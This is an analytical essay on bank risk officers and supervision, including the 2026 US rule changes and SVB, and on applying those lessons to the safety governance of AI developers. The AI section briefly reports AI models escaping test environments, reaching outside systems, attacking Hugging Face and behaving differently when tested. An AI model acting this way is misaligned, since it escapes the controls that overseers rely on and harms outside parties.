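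Examiners can also be wrong. In August 2022, Silicon Valley Bank's examiners rated its exposure to market risk satisfactory and called it adequately controlled, according to *Testimony of Jeremy R. Newell* (2023). If SVB had had a CRO that month who wanted to sell bonds, the chief executive could have cited the examiners' rating in reply. Newell, a bank lawyer and senior fellow at the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, also cited a report in which Congress's auditors said that the Federal Reserve's supervisory actions had "compelled" SVB to remove its previous CRO. Supervisors had good reasons to doubt that officer's experience, but the episode shows that a CRO needs the examiners' confidence as well as the board's.

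### Banks that examiners watch more closely

Examiners spend the most time on large and troubled banks, so simple comparisons make supervision look useless or harmful. Hirtle and colleagues got around this problem by using the structure of the Federal Reserve, which divides the country into 12 districts and supervises each bank holding company from the district where it is based. The biggest companies in each district get extra attention. Two companies with $20 billion of assets and similar businesses might therefore get different amounts of attention, because one is among the largest in its district and the other is not.

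The researchers used confidential records of examiners' hours to confirm that top-ranked companies received more supervision than expected from their size, complexity and ratings. They then matched these companies with lower-ranked ones in other districts that were similar in size, share of local deposits, organisational complexity, mix of lending and other characteristics.

Top-ranked companies had 15% to 25% fewer bad loans, relative to their lending, than matched companies. Their earnings and share returns were also steadier, especially in downturns, and their growth and profits were no worse. The researchers estimated that 20% more supervisory hours were associated with a 9% to 10% fall in earnings volatility, which made a company safer by about as much as an extra 1.5 to 2 percentage points of capital.

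Hirtle and two colleagues published the study in the Journal of Finance in 2020. All three worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises banks. The study's main weakness is that a district's biggest bank may have other advantages, such as weaker competition or a more valuable business to protect, and the researchers acknowledged that they could not rule this out. The study also does not test whether risk managers gained influence. Supervisors might have reduced risk by pressing chief executives directly or by passing on good practices from other banks.

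Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters* (2026), slides from a conference held with the Bank Policy Institute, summarises findings that earlier intervention by supervisors lowers the cost of bank failures to the insurance fund but tightens credit.

### Thrifts that lost their supervisors

A better test would remove supervisors from some banks for reasons unrelated to the banks. Something close to this happened in 1983, and Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) used it in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* to measure the risk taking that supervision had been preventing.

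Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, were lenders that mostly made home loans, and regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised them. In September 1983 the regional bank for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas at a few months' notice. The relocation packages were poor, and 37 of the 48 people in the supervision division resigned. Nearly all of those who stayed were clerks or junior assistants. Only two field agents remained to supervise almost 500 thrifts. Later in the decade, three thrifts per supervisor was considered a normal maximum.

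The rules did not change, and they also applied to federally chartered thrifts elsewhere. Kandrac and Schlusche (2018) estimated that the affected thrifts raised the share of their assets in risky property investments by about seven percentage points. They also grew much faster and used accounting tricks to inflate their reported capital. More of them failed, and the failures cost the insurance fund more, partly because insolvent thrifts stayed open longer. Commercial banks in the same area had a different supervisor and showed no such pattern, so the local property market is unlikely to explain these results.

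Kandrac and Schlusche (2017) reported that the national regulator brought in 250 staff from other districts for six weeks in 1986, and that the additional risk-taking stopped after outside examiners and supervisors arrived. It is hard to think of another cause for the risk-taking that would have started and stopped on those dates.

This is the best causal evidence that supervision restrains risk, but it comes from an extreme case in which supervision nearly vanished just after Congress had allowed thinly capitalised thrifts to make unfamiliar kinds of loans. Halving the number of findings at a large modern bank would be a much smaller change. The study also has no information about risk officers, which the thrifts may not have had.

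Thrifts had both examiners, who checked accounts for technical compliance, and supervisors, who judged the quality of loans and managers and could press directors for changes. This distinction matters to the current argument over what examiners should look at, because the supervisors were the ones who resigned in 1983. Examinations also fell, so the study can't separate the effect of losing supervisors from the effect of fewer examinations, but it doesn't support the idea that checking the accounts is enough.

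### The rule of August 2026

On 27 August 2026, the OCC and the FDIC issued a joint rule, effective 2 November, on when examiners may make formal demands. The law lets the agencies issue orders against an "unsafe or unsound practice" but has never defined the phrase. Under the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), a practice now qualifies only if it departs from generally accepted standards of prudence and, if continued, "is likely to" do material harm to the bank's financial condition or create a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. A practice that has already done material harm also counts.

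MRAs have a lower threshold, requiring harm that examiners could reasonably expect "under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions". Examiners can also issue an MRA for an actual violation of banking law, though the agencies intend to do so only for substantive violations, such as repeated ones or those involving self-dealing.

The agencies set no percentage for "likely", no dollar figure for "material" and no time limit for the harm to occur. In the office loan dispute, an examiner would have to argue that a recession was reasonably foreseeable and that losing $500 million would be material. At a bank with $16 billion of capital and $130 billion of risk-weighted assets, the loss would reduce the capital ratio from 12.3% to 11.9%, so the bank would certainly dispute that it was material. The examiner's best evidence might be the Chief Risk Executive's estimate, so a CRO with good figures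 could become more useful to examiners than before. A CRO who objects on judgment, as Bank E's deputy did to the sugar company, would give them less evidence.

Weak governance now mostly falls into a category called supervisory observations. If a bank keeps leaving its CRO out of decisions on new products, but no serious loss is foreseeable, examiners may tell the bank that this is a weakness, raise it informally with directors, and use the facts when they rate the bank (Federal Register, 2026). But they can't require a plan or any other response, and management doesn't have to show the observation to the board. Even if the bank ignores the same observation at three examinations in a row, examiners can't issue an MRA on that basis alone.

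If a national bank broke the heightened standards by dismissing its Chief Risk Executive without the directors' vote, the OCC would still have to show foreseeable financial harm or use the slower process under section 39.

The agencies kept their older standards for cases against individuals. A loan officer's misconduct would rarely do material harm to a huge bank, so the new definition would have let such people escape enforcement and repeat the conduct at a smaller bank. As a result, a CRO can still face charges over a practice that would no longer justify an order against the bank.

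The OCC expects to issue fewer MRAs and to save banks more than $100 million a year. It acknowledged that the narrower standard could delay the discovery of some risks and, in extreme cases, contribute to a failure. It thought this unlikely because examiners would concentrate on the largest risks. In *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks*, Sanneh (2026) wrote that the change gives banks more responsibility for managing downside risk. Much of that responsibility falls to a bank's CRO.

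### The Federal Reserve's guidance and shorter visits

The Federal Reserve made similar changes through instructions to its staff. It sent them a first memo on 29 October 2025 and released it publicly three weeks later (Fortune, 2025). Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, said the aim was to sharpen the focus of supervision rather than narrow it (Federal Reserve, 2025).

*Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) replaced that memo in April. For an MRA based on a threat to a bank's soundness, staff must find "a significant probability of significant harm" to its finances, or significant harm that has already happened. An enforcement action based on an unsafe practice needs an "abnormal probability of abnormal harm", where abnormal means substantially higher than normal or significant. Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies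 and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026), judged that this met or exceeded what many in the industry had asked for.

Some of the other instructions affect CROs more directly. If a bank finds a serious weakness itself and promptly starts a reasonable repair, examiners will normally record a nonbinding observation instead of an MRA. This gives chief executives a reason to value a CRO who finds problems early. But the CRO who reports one then has no binding demand to cite if the money for repairs runs out in the second year.

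Examiners can no longer give the management rating extra weight in a bank's overall grade. They also need senior approval to compare the same function across several large banks. Those comparisons were one way to notice that a bank's risk department was much weaker than its rivals'.

Examiners may also be spending less time at banks. In September 2026, Comptroller Jonathan Gould said he was limiting the number of days they could spend at the banks they oversee (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks*). If Hirtle and colleagues are right about supervisory hours, the limit could matter as much as the new legal tests. An examiner with fewer days has to drop something, and a private conversation with a CRO who has no urgent complaint is easy to drop. In November, Gould promised to "double down" on deregulation over the next two years (Newsroom America, 2026, *OCC's Gould Vows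 to 'Double Down' on Deregulation*).

### What each side takes from Silicon Valley Bank

The case for these changes owes a lot to testimony that Newell gave Congress in May 2023. He thought that SVB's managers were chiefly to blame. But he argued that its examiners had been assertive enough and had simply worked on the wrong things. He sorted the 31 findings open at the end of 2022 by subject:

| Subject | Open findings |
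|---|---|
| Information technology and security | 13 |
| Liquidity | 6 |
| Lending and credit risk | 3 |
| Governance, audit and risk management in general | 3 |
| Suppliers | 2 |
| Money laundering controls | 2 |
| Trust business | 1 |
| Interest-rate risk | 1 |

Examiners issued their only finding on interest rates in November 2022. They told SVB to correct its model, allowed nearly eight months, and did not tell the bank to reduce the risk. Yet SVB's quarterly filings already showed how exposed it was. Newell concluded that the examiners had no independent view of the danger and were relying on the bank's figures. He also thought that a long, unranked list of findings had distracted SVB's managers. The number of findings is a crude measure of attention, since one may take a week and another a year, but issuing only one on the risk that ruined the bank is hard to defend.

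Newell's evidence on liquidity supports his argument less well. In November 2021 examiners told SVB to improve its cash stress test. This was a demand about process, but it exposed a financial risk, because the improved test showed that the bank was short of cash. Supervisors then failed to enforce the Regulation YY requirement to hold enough liquid assets for a 30-day crisis. Newell criticised them for that and for not citing SVB for having no chief risk officer, which he presumed had made the bank less safe. So he, too, thought that at least one governance problem deserved a formal finding.

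Opponents of the August rule argued that weak controls come before losses. A bank with a weak risk department can look excellent in a boom, when borrowers are paying and profits are rising, so an examiner has no loss to point to. By the time harm is likely, the bank already owns the bad assets and can only sell them at a loss. Some commenters also worried that banks would improve their financial results at the expense of controls. At SVB, examiners had called the risk department immature in April 2020, before the bank bought most of its bonds. Forcing SVB to hire a stronger CRO then would have been far cheaper than hedging in 2022.

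The OCC and FDIC replied that commenters had asserted this link without demonstrating it, and that it did not match the agencies' experience. It is fair to ask for evidence, but outsiders would need the agencies' confidential examination records to provide it.

The agencies also argued that the new MRA standard could have dealt with SVB's risks in time, because a large rise in interest rates was reasonably foreseeable throughout 2022. However, SVB had already bought most of its bonds by the end of 2021, so an MRA in early 2022 could have limited the damage but not prevented those purchases.

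Newell is right that examiners missed the main risk, though the weak risk department was visible first, as his opponents say. Neither point explains why supervisors did so little about what they had found. The new standards may give examiners more time to look at interest rates, but do not make them act faster. Under the Federal Reserve's April guidance, examiners might even have treated SVB's cash shortfall more gently. The bank's own test had found the problem and it was arranging new funding, so apart from the breach of Regulation YY, examiners might have recorded only an observation.

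### Evidence to collect from 2027

Lists of the decisions that CROs opposed would help show whether CROs have lost standing, especially if examiners also noted whether each CRO left within a year of a dispute. Annual proxy statements would show how some CROs' pay compares with the chief executive's. A fall in the number of matters requiring attention (MRAs) will not show whether CROs have lost standing, because the OCC expects that fall whatever happens to them. The number of risk staff would also be a poor guide, since banks are replacing some of them with AI.

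All three agencies changed their approach within about a year, so no large group of American banks will remain under the old one for comparison. Economists could use records of examiners' hours, as Hirtle and colleagues did, and compare banks that lose many examiner days with similar banks that lose few. If CROs depend on supervisors, banks that lose many days should overrule their CROs more often and move into riskier lending. If boards now protect CROs well enough without supervisors, the two groups should behave alike.

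Small banks allow a cleaner comparison. *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle* (Sanneh, 2026) reported that as many as 188 more community banks may qualify for less frequent examinations under a recent housing law. Economists could compare these banks with ones that just miss qualifying. But many banks of this size have no CRO, so economists would learn more about how examinations affect risk than about how they affect risk officers.

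If the economy stays healthy, bad loans will be a slow and misleading measure, because closer supervision made the most difference in downturns. The mix of new lending should give an earlier warning, because the thrifts changed what they invested in well before most of the failures.

The rule bars examiners from tracking how a bank responds to a supervisory observation, beyond their normal examination records. Researchers who want to know whether banks ignored warnings about a sidelined CRO, and what happened to those banks afterwards, would therefore have to piece the history together from successive reports, which are confidential. One commenter asked the agencies to seek public views on the rule after about three years, but the agencies declined to commit to this.

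## What the bank evidence can and cannot tell AI developers

Companies that build the most capable AI models also employ people who may have to argue against releasing a profitable product. A model might help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's computers, and most of the harm would fall on people with no stake in the developer. As at a bank, the profit lost through caution is easier to see than the harm it prevents. Some writers have therefore proposed that AI developers organise risk management as banks do.

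### The three lines at an AI company

The most detailed proposal is Schuett's *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), written at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. In its sample chart, research and product teams form the first line and manage the risks of what they build. A CRO leads a risk management team in the second line, alongside legal and compliance staff. Internal audit is the third line, and the board has a risk committee and an audit committee.

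Schuett expected this structure to expose gaps between teams, make risk management more effective and help directors oversee executives. For example, one team might test a model on biology and another might test it on hacking, while nobody checks whether the model behaves differently when it detects a test. A CRO responsible for the whole company should notice that gap.

In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% said their organisations used the three lines model, but Schuett reported finding no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. Critics say that each line may relax because it expects another to catch mistakes, and that the second line may see only what the first chooses to show it. Schuett also doubted that findings from other industries would apply to AI companies, which concentrate on research and whose technology has unusually broad uses. Schuett argued that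 companies should ask how to implement the model well instead of whether it works. This advice is practical, but a company that cannot measure whether the model works will also struggle to tell a good implementation from a bad one.

A later guest commentary, AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025), recommends that AI developers follow the financial practice of assigning each type of risk an owner and having the owners meet as a committee. It also notes that most risk management techniques evolved to protect a particular company, while some of the worst AI harms would fall on society. A developer could therefore copy a bank's risk department exactly and still leave the public exposed, unless the department also counted harm to people outside the company.

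The best reason for AI developers to borrow ideas from banks is that the incentives are similar. Lehman's executives overruled a CRO whose advice would have lost them deals, and an AI executive facing a rival's launch has much the same motive to overrule a risk officer. This argument doesn't depend on any estimate of how much CROs reduce losses.

### What three developers have disclosed

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, a policy on which model capabilities are dangerous, what safeguards they require and who decides. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements and uses its older *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, for its own decisions. According to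 OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company was still applying the *Preparedness Framework* in September 2026, although eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) had reported in August that it was preparing a new version.

The table compares these arrangements with the strictest bank provision on each point. "Not stated" means the company's current framework (for OpenAI, the *Frontier Governance Framework*) does not cover the point. The company may have an internal rule or describe one elsewhere.

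| | Strictest bank provision | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer or body | CRO | Responsible Scaling Officer | Safety Advisory Group of company leaders | Launch Review forum |
| Appointment and removal | Directors approve both (OCC); regulator also vets candidates (Britain) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Pay | Board or risk committee approves (OCC) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
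| Access to the board | Direct reporting line and private meetings (Basel) | Board receives approved risk reports and quarterly updates on alleged breaches of the policy | Board committee oversees decisions and can delay a release | Alphabet directors sit on a council with senior managers; direct access for safety staff not stated |
| Disagreement with the chief executive | CRO must report it to the board (OCC) | Both must approve; procedure for a split not stated | Leadership can reject the group's advice; duty to tell the board not stated | Escalation procedures exist; details not stated |
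| Vacancy | Bank must submit a candidate within 12 weeks (Britain) | Company must maintain the post; time limit not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Outside supervisor | Examiners with continuing access and power to demand changes | No equivalent; evaluators work inside by invitation | No equivalent | No equivalent |

The blanks follow a pattern that the Financial Stability Board found in bank rules in 2013. The more directly a provision dealt with conflict between the CRO and management, the less common it was.

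Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has the most formal power. The officer and the chief executive jointly decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead, and the officer also reviews major contracts and oversees resources for the policy. But if the chief executive can replace the officer alone, he might get around a refusal by appointing someone else. The policy also does not bar the officer from holding another job. In October 2024, Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer. Holding both jobs is close to the "dual hatting" that the Basel Committee discourages.

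The value of a board vote at Anthropic would depend on who controls the board. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for a planned public share sale, a Long-Term Benefit Trust of financially disinterested trustees can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company owned by the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the filing, the blogger Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The president, Daniela Amodei, also chairs the board, so an officer who appealed to the chair would be appealing to an executive.

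In the summer of 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and split the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it. A spokesperson told Constantin (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026) that separate leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. OpenAI had not previously named the executive in charge of this work. One person overseeing the specialists can add up the total risk, as the Basel Committee wants CROs to do, but the reporting line does not show whether that person can go to the directors.

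Google has disclosed the least. In its framework, Google says it has assigned responsibilities and set up escalation procedures, but it names no officer or committee. Google (2026) separately reported that a Launch Review forum approves model releases. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a GovAI team member, argues that readers still can't tell who can block a deployment or what happens when teams disagree.

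### A disputed release

Suppose a developer's safety officer believes that users will defeat a new model's safeguards against biological misuse within weeks. The chief executive thinks the safeguards will hold, and a rival plans to launch a similar model next month.

At Anthropic, the officer's refusal appears to block the release, though the policy does not explain how to resolve the disagreement. If the officer gives in and approves the risk report, the board and the trust promptly receive it with internal feedback, so they could read the staff's objections, but only after the decision. The board and the trust must approve the report themselves if the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that the model adds little to the danger already posed by other companies' models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* described this requirement as an additional commitment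 for special cases.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group would recommend stronger safeguards, and company leaders could reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can then delay the release until the safety concerns are resolved, according to OpenAI (2025). To use this power, the committee has to hear about the dispute in time. The *Frontier Governance Framework* requires the company to present material changes to it to the committee, but does not require anyone to tell the committee when leaders have rejected the group's advice on a particular model. At Google, the dispute would presumably go to the Launch Review forum, and outsiders do not know who would win.

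Anthropic and OpenAI have both recently held back work for safety reasons. eWeek reported that OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of one kind in August after a model had reached outside systems during a test. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). These pauses are evidence that executives will sometimes make large sacrifices for safety, but we can't infer from them what would happen if a safety officer wanted a pause and the chief executive did not, which was the situation at Lehman.

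### What the law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including their internal governance practices. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law does not require a safety officer, but it protects employees who assess or manage critical risks from retaliation if they report a serious danger. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. A safety officer who lost the job after making such a report could sue. A dismissed CRO has less protection under the OCC's guidelines. But the safety officer would have to prove retaliation, and the developer could cite poor performance or a reorganisation, as HBOS cited a restructuring.

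SB 53 also gives developers a simple way to bind themselves. If a developer promised in its legal framework that only the board could remove the safety officer, it could be fined for breaking that promise. But OpenAI and Anthropic have separated their legal frameworks from their own safety policies, and promises made only in those policies may be harder to enforce. Developers can also amend the legal framework if they publish the change and their reasons within 30 days.

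The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to bank rules. It divides responsibility much as the three lines do, with oversight at board level, executives who own the risks, separate support and monitoring, and independent assurance. It gives a CRO as an example of the executive in charge of monitoring, who should not also run research or product development. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. For EU purposes, OpenAI assigns oversight to the directors of its Irish subsidiary. This may recreate a problem the OCC had with national banks, whose boards could not always see or control the risks their parent companies gave them.

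New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, adds similar duties to publish frameworks and report incidents. It creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks, but the act does not provide for examiners who work inside AI companies.

The federal arrangements concern models more than organisations. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework to give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July, and an October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. An executive who expects the government to test a model has more reason to listen to a safety officer who has found a flaw in it. But a government tester who sees only the model will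 not learn that the officer objected.

None of these laws or arrangements requires directors to vote before a developer removes its safety officer.

### Too few companies and no record of losses

Ellul and Yerramilli could study tail risk because dozens of banks had daily share prices. No comparable data exist for AI. There are only a few leading developers, the gravest harms have never happened, and a developer's worst days on the stock market might just be days when a rival launched a better model.

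A few years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that better governance had reduced the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that five developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. The chance that none of them does so in three years is 0.99¹⁵, or 86%. If better governance halved each developer's annual risk to 0.5%, the chance would be 93%. Researchers who observed three quiet years could hardly tell whether the risk had been halved, even though halving it would be a major achievement.

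AI incidents short of a catastrophe are common enough that researchers could compare how often they happen at companies with stronger and weaker safety officers. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But nobody knows how closely these incidents track the risk of a catastrophe, whereas bad loans are part of the losses that ruin a bank. Companies that look harder for incidents will also find more of them.

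The disappointing results from banks that had to add CROs and committees do not transfer to AI companies either. They are a reason not to assume that having a safety officer is a safeguard in itself, but they cannot show that a powerful officer would be useless there.

### Harm that capital cannot absorb

If a bank's risk managers are wrong, its owners' capital takes the first losses, and a supervisor who doubts the managers can require the bank to hold more capital.

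No AI developer could hold enough money to offer the same protection. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's funds on hand at $131 billion. One danger that Anthropic's policy covers is a weapon with consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19, which killed millions of people and cost the world economy trillions of dollars. Even after a smaller accident, money can compensate only some of the victims and can't reverse any deaths.

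Shareholders of an AI developer, like those of a thinly capitalised bank, can lose only what they invested, but a much larger part of the possible harm falls on other people than in banking. This difference makes the bank evidence less useful and worsens the underlying problem that shareholders don't bear the full losses from the risks their company takes. If directors accept the risk on that basis, any restraint must come from outside the company.

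### Evaluators in place of examiners

A bank's CRO may owe part of their influence to resident examiners, and some AI developers are trying to create a similar presence. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, describes "embedded evaluators", outsiders with access like an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with them, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence encouraged similar steps across the industry. Amodei wants legislation to include these evaluators, along with risk assessments, audits and limits on the pace of development.

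An embedded evaluator could hear a safety officer's concerns early and check whether the developer's published account matches what its staff believe. But SVB's examiners had access to the bank, and that alone was not enough to make it act in time. Evaluators who need the developer's invitation have less power than bank examiners, and if the developer also pays them or can replace them, they face some of the same pressures as the safety officer.

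### Limits without numbers

A bank can cap its bond holdings because it can estimate how much they would lose in a recession, but AI developers have no such estimates to work from. OpenAI counts more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident as severe harm, but it sets no limit on how likely such an incident may be. It defines its capability tiers in words rather than numbers, for example by whether a model can help a novice create a known biological threat. A precise-looking budget for catastrophic risk would therefore rest on guesses, and Michael Power's complaint about risk appetite would apply more strongly than it does at a bank.

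AI developers can learn more from how banks evaded their limits than from the limits themselves. JPMorgan and SVB both changed a model's assumptions when measured risk became inconvenient. Google DeepMind's framework lets the company update an early warning threshold if a model reaches it but the company judges that the model is still far from a dangerous capability. That can be sensible, since a test may turn out to be too easy. But the company should have to show directors the result under both the old and new thresholds, and someone outside the team that wants to release the model should approve the change.

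Comparisons with rivals need the same scrutiny. Google may consider whether other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, and Anthropic allows arguments about marginal risk. Each company's reasoning can be correct while the danger from all of them keeps growing. Lehman dropped its cap on buyout loans under similar pressure from rivals. Anthropic requires its board and trust to approve marginal-risk arguments, which is a good safeguard that other developers could copy.

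### Protections worth adapting

Protection from removal is the bank measure most likely to carry over to AI developers, because anyone whose boss can dismiss them for objecting has a reason to keep quiet, whether or not they work at a bank. The EU's bank rule is a better model than the OCC's because it leaves the decision to people who oversee the executives. At Anthropic, that might mean the directors whom the trust elects. The protection has limits, since SVB failed even though its risk committee already controlled the CRO's dismissal.

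A duty to report disagreement to the board should also work for AI developers, but the reports would need to come sooner. A bank can often sell a bad position later, though it may take a loss. A developer can withdraw a model from its own service, but it cannot recall stolen copies or copies it has published for download. Quarterly reports, which are enough for Regulation YY, would arrive too late for some releases. The safety officer should have to send any serious unresolved objection to the directors before the company releases a model or starts using a dangerous one internally.

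Limits on vacancies need a larger change, because a developer might train and release a new model within Britain's 12-week limit. Tying the limit to decisions would make more sense, so that a developer with no safety officer could not release a model above a danger threshold until a board-approved deputy had signed off. A developer that split the job among several people would have to name one of them as responsible for all of it.

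All of these protections could fail if the safety officer comes to serve the interests of the people building the models. AI companies may be especially prone to this, since safety staff often need the developers' help to understand a new model and may own shares that rise with its success.

### The cost of waiting for better evidence

Nobody has shown that these protections prevent accidents at AI companies, which is a reasonable objection to adopting them. The same objection applies to a developer's existing arrangements, including any that rely on the chief executive's judgment alone to decide whether to replace the safety officer. A developer that waits for evidence as good as Ellul and Yerramilli's would be waiting for many companies to suffer many measurable losses, the worst of which the safety officer is supposed to prevent.

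An AI developer also risks less by requiring a board vote to dismiss its risk officer than by going without one. If the vote proves useless, the company has lost a few minutes of its directors' time and can repeal the rule. Without the vote, it might dismiss a good officer before a disastrous release, and adopting the rule afterward wouldn't undo the damage.

This reasoning could justify almost any precaution if developers ignored the drawbacks. Copying a bank's full set of committees, policies and audits might take skilled people away from testing models, or delay a model that helps defend against attacks. A protected safety officer could also be mistaken, and directors need to be able to remove one who is. The argument is strongest for rules that take few resources, are easy to reverse and address a known weakness, and much weaker for a risk department as large as Lehman's.
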